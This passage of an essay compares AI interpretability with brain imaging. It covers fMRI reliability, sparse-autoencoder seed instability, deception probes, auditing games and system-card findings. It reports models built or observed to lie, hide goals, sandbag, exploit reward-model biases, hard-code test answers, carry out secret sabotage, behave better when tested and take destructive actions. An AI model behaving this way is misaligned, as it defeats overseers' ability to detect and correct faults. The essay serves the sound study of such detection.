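Those experiments varied widely in their tasks, volunteers and methods of analysis, and some used outdated scanners, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer datasets. One came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, in which 45 people did seven tasks twice, about 140 days apart. The other came from a study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, 20 of whom did four tasks twice, about 79 days apart. All 11 tasks strongly activated their target region in the group as a whole. The average ICC for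 those regions was 0.251 in the first dataset and 0.309 in the second, and none of the regions reached the good range.

The scanners themselves worked well. Average cortical thickness, which comes from a structural scan, had an ICC of about 0.95 in one dataset and 0.94 in the other.

### The reply, and the thousands of volunteers

In *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) welcomed the study but objected that reliability depends on what researchers measure. Elliott's team had mostly averaged the signal over a region. A multivariate measure instead gives each voxel its own weight and adds up the results, much as a probe does with network activations. The reply's preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, reports ICCs above 0.75 for such measures in eight studies of pain and in a large study of emotional pictures.

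Those were short-term retests, though, while the retests in Elliott's two datasets came months later. One well-known multivariate measure of pain has an ICC of 0.84 within a single day, and needs at least 60 trials per person to reach the excellent range. Elliott's team also recommended multivariate measures and warned against assigning a single reliability figure to all task fMRI.

The preprint also argues that some uses don't require ranking people, which I think is the stronger point for diagnosis. A measure may only need to show reliably that a mental state is present. The preprint calls this "task reliability" and reports that it was excellent over about four months in the same Human Connectome Project data. By analogy, a scan could be good for detecting when a model is lying and still be bad for comparing how much two models lie.

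Low reliability also makes it harder to link differences between people's scans to another measure. By the formula behind Vul's ceiling on correlations, an ICC of 0.397 reduces a true correlation of 0.3 to an observed one of about 0.19, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a study would then need more than 214 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. With a perfectly reliable scan, about 85 would be enough, but the median fMRI study had fewer than 30.

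Even with better scans, studies would need large samples, because many of the true correlations are probably small. For a correlation of 0.1, a study needs roughly 2,000 people with a typical task measure and nearly 800 with a perfectly reliable one. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. They use the term for studies that link ordinary differences between people's brains to differences in cognition or psychiatric symptoms.

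Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the problem is worst when researchers test each voxel separately, and that multivariate models need fewer participants. A 2023 editorial on personality neuroscience, *an emerging field with bright prospects*, likewise says that studies of individual differences don't always need samples that large. The requirement for thousands of participants therefore applies to one common kind of study and isn't a minimum for all fMRI research.

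Interpretability researchers mostly study one model at a time, so they rarely need to rank models against each other. But a study meant to show that models with a stronger "deception" feature also lie more would be an association study, with models in place of people. Few companies train large models from scratch, so even 85 models would be hard to find for a sample.

### The same SAE, trained twice

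Running the same tool on the same model with the same text and settings gives the same numbers, apart from trivial rounding differences. This consistency is an advantage over fMRI, but it doesn't make the result right. Useful retests change something that shouldn't affect the result. For example, when Méloux's team resampled the prompts, the circuits they found overlapped by only 0.56 on average.

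The obvious way to retest an SAE is to train it again with a different random seed, which sets the numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

Feature 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to feature 500 in another, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features up. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations from it. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner for both directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold isn't strict, since it allows an angle of up to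 about 46 degrees.

Two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160m, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30 per cent. The researchers then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these orphan features would have passed an explanation test, although shared features scored better on average. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest partner in the second SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who fails to find a "deception" feature in one SAE might therefore have found it in one trained with another seed.

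Overlap also fell as the dictionaries grew, which weakens the hope that a big enough dictionary will converge on the full list of a model's concepts. Overlap rose with longer training. It was also higher for the older, standard SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features, than for the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. These differences may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller dictionaries and standard SAEs.

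### How consistent can features be?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and propose measuring it by pairing the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model scored about 0.80.

That figure isn't comparable with the 30 or 42 per cent, because it is an average similarity and those are shares of features. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared.

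Song's team also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, at least on artificial data, where TopK scored 0.97 for recovering the true features and a standard SAE scored 0.63. The test suited TopK because the data had 16 true features, with at most three active at once. The researchers gave the SAE exactly those numbers, but nobody knows the right ones for a language model.

There is a mathematical argument behind the result. If every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two different sums give the same activation, then enough data fixes the features uniquely, apart from their order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

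k × (number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary)²

examples. For the artificial data, that comes to 3 × 560², or 940,800. The team used 50,000 and did well anyway, so the guarantee asks for more than is strictly necessary. But for an SAE with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, the number is far larger than any dataset could be. The theorem shows that consistent features are possible in principle and gives little reason to expect them in practice.

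### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They then checked how often each feature in one SAE had a close match in the other 95. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

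When the team deleted a batch of stable features, the SAE's reconstruction got much worse, and so did the model's next-token predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Deleting four times as many unstable features had only a modest effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

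Although the unstable features' individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they weren't simply noise. In the same way, two surveyors can map a field with axes at different angles, and each can locate every point even though their coordinates differ.

The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 came back about a quarter of the time, and the other 80 almost every time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens of text.

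*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats variation between seeds as estimation error, which ordinary statistics can handle, and non-identifiability as a separate, deeper problem. The GPT-2 results suggest that some of the variation between seeds is due to non-identifiability. If several sets of axes describe a region equally well, averaging over seeds won't show which set the model uses, and it may not use any particular one.

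The type of SAE makes a large difference. These results are for the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 features active at a time:

| SAE type | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trains at several levels of sparsity) | 88% | 72% | 3% |

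A standard SAE is very stable but explains less of the network's activity. The last two types look like reasonable compromises, at least on a model as small and old as GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more stable SAE from several runs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much as an ordinary TopK SAE, stayed competitive on standard benchmarks and had far fewer unstable features. The method needed only a modest number of runs. Other researchers have tried tying features to real data points, or training SAEs on text the model wrote.

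In a safety scan, I would be wary of discarding features that don't recur. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and the team judged their importance by their average effects over ordinary text. A feature that matters only when a model is deceiving someone could look unimportant on that measure.

Checking stability is still useful because it reveals problems that explanation scores don't. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score well, as in the experiments by Heap's team, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

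### When the model itself has changed

Amodei's checkup involves scanning a model, correcting its fault and scanning it again. Repeat scans of an unchanged model should give the same result, but a scan after the correction should give a different result if the correction worked.

It is less clear how much of an explanation stays the same when developers retrain a model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and others that identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures, so at least some features don't seem to be accidents of one training run. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which a different random initialisation could radically change an explanation. Both findings can be true, since two models may share many concepts and still combine them differently on a given input.

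A model's algorithm could also stay the same but move to other components. Suppose that, in the small network where A and B both copy the input, the first training run leaves only A working and the second leaves only B. Circuit diagrams of the two versions would share no internal component, although both versions copy the input to the output. The old explanation would still describe how the network solves the task, but an alarm set on A would stop working without warning.

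Comparing scans of two versions is also difficult because the developer will often train a new SAE for the new version. A 40 per cent match between its features and the old ones would not show that the model had changed drastically, because Paulo and Belrose got 42 per cent on Pythia without changing the model.

The remedy is to train several SAEs on each version and compare the variation between versions with the variation between seeds. The ICC makes the same comparison, but with people instead of models. Suppose the scan flags 2, 5 and 8 per cent of answers as deceptive using three SAEs trained on the old version, and 3, 6 and 9 per cent using three trained on the new one. The average rises by one percentage point, but a developer who had trained only one SAE for each version could have reported anything from a rise of seven points to a fall of five.

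An easier option is to start both SAEs from the same seed, or to start the new one from the old one. More of their features would probably match, but partly because of the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in a public collection, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers. An SAE that inherits its features from the old version may also take longer to detect a new fault.

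For a company that has to repeat its scan after every update, real differences between versions matter most, because the scan is meant to detect them. Measurement noise matters least, since the company can reduce it by running more text through the model. Variation between seeds is harder to dismiss. It does little harm if the features change but the scan still flags the same answers. But if the flagged answers change with the seed, the company can't tell whether its update fixed the model.

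## What a diagnostic scan would have to show

A scan can give the same wrong result every time, so researchers need to check it against a *reference standard*, some other way of establishing who has the condition. For a suspected tumour, this is usually a biopsy. Comparing the scan with the reference standard over many cases gives its *sensitivity* (the medical name for recall), which is the share of cases with the condition that it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of cases without the condition that it correctly clears.

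A patient who tests positive wants to know the *positive predictive value* (also called precision), which is the share of positive results that are correct. The *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on how common the condition is, just as Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area depended on his prior.

### An alarm for a rare fault

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest ones. A company runs it on 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive.

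| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 3,996 | 4,076 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 95,904 | 95,924 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 4,076 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are correct. If half the transcripts were deceptive, as in some test sets, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore do well in a paper's tests and still raise mostly false alarms in use, when deception is rare.

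The detector would still be useful as a filter. A flagged transcript is about 20 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random, and a company that read all 4,076 flagged transcripts would find 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Adding a different detector with the same error rates would help if the two made their mistakes independently. Both would then flag the same 64 deceptive transcripts and about 160 honest ones, so 29 per cent of the transcripts flagged by both would be deceptive. Running the first detector again would not help, because it would make the same mistakes.

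The negative predictive value is 99.98 per cent, only slightly above the 99.9 per cent of transcripts that were honest to begin with.

Amodei wants a checkup for whole models, which is even harder if the fault rarely shows. If one model never deceives anyone and another does so in 1 transcript out of 1,000, the detector would flag 4 per cent of the first model's transcripts and 4.076 per cent of the second's. Even with 100,000 transcripts from each, chance alone would typically shift each figure by about 0.06 percentage points. A slight change in what users ask about could easily shift either figure by more.

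### Whole-body scans of healthy people

Private companies already sell whole-body MRI to people without symptoms. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*, a review for radiologists, reports that these scans detect cancer in 1 to 2 per cent of such people and incidental findings (abnormalities nobody was looking for) in up to 97 per cent. No data show that the people scanned live longer. Some of the cancers may also be overdiagnosed, which means they are real but would never have caused harm.

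*Clinical value of whole-body magnetic resonance imaging in health screening* reports at least one finding in 20 of 22 healthy adults. The most common was a hydrocele, a usually harmless build-up of fluid around a testicle, which 11 of the 18 men had. One person had a suspected tumour. The radiologists recommended further tests for 68 per cent of the group.

Researchers have to follow people until they have a final diagnosis to count false alarms, so Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018) collected diagnoses as well as findings in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*. A developer who searched 30 million features for anything odd would also be bound to find plenty. Developers have no test for a suspicious feature that is as trusted as the biopsy a radiologist can request for a suspicious lump.

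### fMRI as a lie detector

fMRI lie detection is the closest precedent for a scan that detects deception. In 2002 Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that five brain areas were strongly active when people hid information but not when they told the truth. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, the result led to speculation about scanners in airports and courtrooms. Langleben thought fMRI might beat the polygraph because a scanner can check thousands of brain regions, while a polygraph records only skin conductance, breathing and blood pressure. Checking that many regions also creates more chances for a false positive.

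*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains the usual theory of lying, which is that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it. Researchers therefore compare scans of people lying with scans of people telling the truth and look for signs of this conflict. Concluding from those signs that someone is lying is a reverse inference, and it can be wrong because people can also feel conflicted about an honest answer that embarrasses them.

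Two American companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, went on to sell fMRI lie detection. Laboratory studies often claimed an accuracy of 90 per cent or more, but *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that these studies tested willing, fairly relaxed people under controlled conditions. Even if the scans were 90 per cent accurate for both liars and honest people in an airport, they would flag many innocent travellers. Among a million passengers, ten of whom were planning an attack, the scans would flag nine of the ten and about 100,000 innocent people.

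In *United States v. Semrau*, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud offered a Cephos scan as evidence that he was telling the truth. A federal court in Tennessee excluded it in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. A main reason was that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) found that nearly every article by independent researchers acknowledged that the technology was not ready for criminal courts.

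The laboratory studies had a reference standard because the experimenters told people when to lie. But someone who lies about a playing card on request is cooperating and has little to lose. A defendant may be frightened whether or not he is lying, and may have told his story so often that he no longer has to suppress the truth. To measure accuracy on real lies, researchers would need many scans of people with a lot at stake, and would have to find out afterwards, without relying on the scans, who had lied.

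### Depression on a scan

Psychiatrists have long hoped that brain scans would supply *biomarkers*, measurable biological signs that could support a diagnosis. *Can we diagnose mental disorders in children?* cites three reviews in which classifiers trained on brain images identified major depression with median accuracies of 79, 82 and 86.7 per cent. Yet according to *Personalized Diagnosis and Treatment for Neuroimaging in Depressive Disorders*, a 2022 review, candidate biomarkers for depression had not entered clinical practice.

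One reason for doubt is that the reported accuracy figures may be wrong. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem. Small test sets make such errors more likely. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60 per cent will score 75 per cent or more in about one in eight tests on 20 people, and high scores are easier to publish.

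Even a scan that really was 80 per cent accurate would be of limited use in screening. If 1 person in 20 has depression and the scan has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, only 17 per cent of the people it flags will have depression. Most studies have compared patients with healthy people, but psychiatrists often need to tell depression apart from illnesses that resemble it.

Psychiatrists' diagnoses, the reference standard for these scans, are also fallible. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* notes that psychiatrists diagnose from observation and from what patients tell them, both of which are subjective. A classifier trained on those diagnoses learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes. When the scan and the psychiatrist disagree, the study counts the scan as wrong, so it cannot show that the scan was better.

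### Probes for deception

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI have run into most of these difficulties. One of the best-known attempts is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on network activations from pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, and reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

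When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work for *Did You Lie?*, it could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper described setting the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary responses would exceed it, but the code set it using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the responses. Setting the threshold as described reduced sensitivity to 73.2 per cent. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, the share of alarms that were correct would fall only from about 9 per cent to about 7 per cent. But the probe would miss 27 per cent of the deceptive responses instead of 4 per cent, a serious problem for anyone relying on a clean result.

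The team then compared prompted lies with trained ones. It built 13 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers give a fault to study it. One always treated its user as female. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form. When asked directly, it answered that it didn't know the user's gender, although it had just written in its reasoning that it did.

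The team measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the model organisms. A detector that used the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The team also trained a new probe on the moment when the model answers "did you lie?". It fell from 0.81 to 0.65, the highest of the three scores on the model organisms.

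A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the team had used that reasoning to decide which answers were lies. Still, anyone with access to a model's reasoning should read it before trying a probe.

Part of the probes' problem was where the alarm threshold was set. The *AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. For the Apollo probe it fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. But a company using the probe would have to pick a threshold without knowing how its own model's lies would score.

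### Which answers are really lies?

All these figures assume that the labels in the test set are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. Deception is strategic when a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect deceives birds without any strategy. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her.

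Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The test would label this answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing a liar's dialogue as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

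Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen might have been a sincere mistake.

Role-play is the AI version of the playing-card lie, since both involve following an instruction to say something false. A probe trained on role-play examples may detect compliance with the instruction. Smith and colleagues accept that it might also detect strategic deception, but nobody can check this without clear cases to test it on.

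One remedy is to use only cases where the model's written reasoning reveals the lie, as the AI Security Institute did. This gives good labels for now, but it leaves out lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal, which are the ones a scan would be most useful for detecting. *Did You Lie?* acknowledges that labeling lies is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method already catches.

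### The best results so far

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of this problem by choosing a simpler task, which is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. In nearly all of their 163,016 training transcripts, the falsehood contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They also use larger probes that can combine information from several layers and many tokens.

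They tested the probes on AI agents doing office and computing tasks, some of which had a secret side task, such as sabotage. After each step, the team inserted a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent on one collection of tasks and 98.0 on another, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 for the strongest monitors that only read the agent's actions. The gap was much wider when thresholds were set to allow 1 per cent false alarms. On the largest Qwen model, one type of probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model, at a small fraction of the cost.

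This is good evidence that probes can compete with behavioural monitoring. But the comparison left out monitors that read the agent's reasoning, and the agents were given the side task in their instructions, so they were again lying on request. The false alarm rate is also per step, so if the errors were independent, an honest task with 50 steps would set off at least one alarm about 40 per cent of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a challenge in real use.

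The team also tested eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from the AI Security Institute. Its most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 90.8 per cent on these models, far better than earlier probes had achieved on similar ones. A much simpler method did as well, with a median of 91.3 per cent. The team asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", without looking at any internal activations.

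One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. When the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but a developer who had scanned only free-tier conversations would have missed the fault.

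The AUROC was only 63 per cent for another model, which deliberately underperformed in mathematics. The team argues that this model, too, may not have believed it had the goal, and supports this with further experiments. That could be right, but without an independent check on what a model believes, researchers can always explain a missed lie by saying that the model wasn't lying.

None of these tests used models trained to evade the detector, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate it would be on models that were.

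### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for an unknown fault, which is closer to what Amodei means by a checkup. The exercise he described appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of the *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. *Did You Lie?* rates the evidence for this hidden goal among the strongest in the field, because the model also exploited biases that the researchers had held back from its training.

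Three of the four teams found the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, and used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only query the model from outside, and it failed. Access clearly helped, but the game doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability and how much from reading the training data. The teams had no models without such a goal to examine, so nobody could measure how often they would raise false alarms.

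A later game, Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did include healthy models. One team trained five models, two of which *sandbagged*, meaning they concealed their abilities on some tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three healthy models, which for a diagnostic test would be a sensitivity of one in two and a specificity of zero.

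The probes did better than the team as a whole. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the investigators had trouble deciding how far to trust them. In the next round, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved healthy models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. Five models and one team of investigators are too few to establish an error rate, but the false alarms show why the lack of healthy models in the earlier game matters.

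In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could chat with a model and use one other tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

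| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many automatically generated openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed its internal activations helped on some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. Their one striking success was on a model biased against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's score from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

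The agent is partly to blame. In one case the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the model cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Steering for honesty did harm in a different way, by often making models report faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these, much as doctors do on incidental findings.

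### What developers report

Anthropic, which aims to reliably detect most problems by 2027, now regularly uses interpretability when it assesses new models. The results appear in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish alongside a model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes software that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1 per cent. The flagged transcripts included cases of manipulation and of the model bypassing security. Features used this way serve as a filter, which can be useful even if most of what it flags is a false alarm.

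The same summary describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which became active when the model could not delete some files and proposed emptying them instead. The feature responds to words like "dishonest", so it may have tracked only the topic of wrongdoing, just as a "deception" feature can track only the topic of deception.

In June, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The actions could be observed without interpretability tools, but the analyses added a claim about what the model represented while it acted. That claim matters because a model that doesn't represent an action as harmful needs different training from one that does and takes it anyway. Judging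 the strength of this evidence would require knowing how often the same features are active when the model does something harmless.

Internal analysis may contribute most when a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the model's card as saying that the model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning the difference, so reading its output isn't enough to detect this. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested and found that the model behaved more deceptively. A purely behavioural test would have recorded only the better behaviour. Nanda's doubts about removing the "fake" and "fictional" vectors may apply here too, though.

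*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card for being open about its limits but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods justify. One concern is that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one under test. If several of them agree that a model is safe, they may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would be little more evidence than a single evaluator's verdict.

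## Why brain-based explanations persuade

Most readers of a system card can't check its analyses, so they judge an explanation partly by how convincing it sounds. Psychologists have tested how people judge explanations of the human mind and found that irrelevant talk about the brain can make a bad explanation sound better. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* calls this the *seductive allure effect* and describes it as a weakness of people without advanced training. Most of the effect in these experiments came from words about the brain, rather than from the vivid pictures that the argument from precedent starts with.

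### A circular explanation that mentions the brain

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 per cent of people know this, when the true figure is 50. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) used the curse of knowledge and 17 other findings to test whether irrelevant neuroscience interferes with people's judgement.

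For each finding, they wrote a good explanation and a bad one. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. They also wrote a second version of each explanation, adding that brain scans linked the curse to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The addition explains nothing, because any mental habit must involve some part of the brain.

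Eighty-one novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated the explanations from −3 to 3, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). All three groups preferred the good explanations. Mentioning the brain raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the brain was mentioned.

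The experiment was flawed, though, because the two versions differed in more than their mention of the brain. The plain version gave the circular explanation in a single sentence, which said that the curse of knowledge happens because people make more mistakes about others' knowledge. The brain version put the frontal lobes after "because" and moved the restatement to a separate sentence, where it was harder to recognise as circular. The brain version was also longer. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* that either difference could have produced the result, even if readers had no special respect for neuroscience.

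### What the pictures add

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) is the best-known evidence that brain pictures persuade people. In the study, 156 students read invented news articles with bad arguments. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability, because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The students rated the scientific reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain picture than with a bar chart or no image.

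But the chart and the picture did not contain quite the same information. The bars gave one total for the whole temporal lobe, while the picture showed similar patches in similar places, which slightly better supports the claim that the two activities have something in common. In a second experiment, a brain picture did better than a coloured map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. This result was borderline, since its t value of 1.85 meets the usual 0.05 threshold only if one tests for a difference in one direction.

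The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Among 108 students, those who saw it with a brain picture agreed more strongly that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The difference was 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this work but had trouble reproducing the basic effect, so they repeated the third experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The picture may therefore have some effect, but probably at most about half the original one. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found little or no benefit from brain pictures in three experiments with 988 people.

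By then, other researchers had cited the original study in medical, educational and legal discussions, often in much stronger terms than McCabe and Castel had used. Courts were an obvious worry, but Michael and colleagues cite research on mock juries in which brain images had little or no independent influence on verdicts. They also cite a study in which a *written* account of fMRI evidence led to more guilty verdicts.

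Michael's team considered whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. If so, irrelevant brain text should have become less persuasive too. They repeated Weisberg's experiment five times, using only the bad explanations, and the text still raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. That is about 6.7 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 2.4 per cent for the picture. The team warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the picture accompanied an article that was already about brain scans. The article may have already impressed readers so much that the picture could add little.

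Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested text and pictures in the same experiment. They also fixed the flaw in Weisberg's design by leaving the explanation intact and adding the irrelevant neuroscience as a separate sentence at the end. Ninety-one students rated explanations with no addition, with the brain sentence, or with the brain sentence and an fMRI picture. The sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and the picture added another 0.05, which is easily explained by chance. Good explanations scored 0.70 points higher than circular ones, so in this experiment adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings at least as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one.

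Once people have read an explanation that mentions the brain, adding a brain picture seems to make little difference. This evidence doesn't show what effect a picture would have on its own, but published scans nearly always come with text about the brain.

### The brain, or anything underneath?

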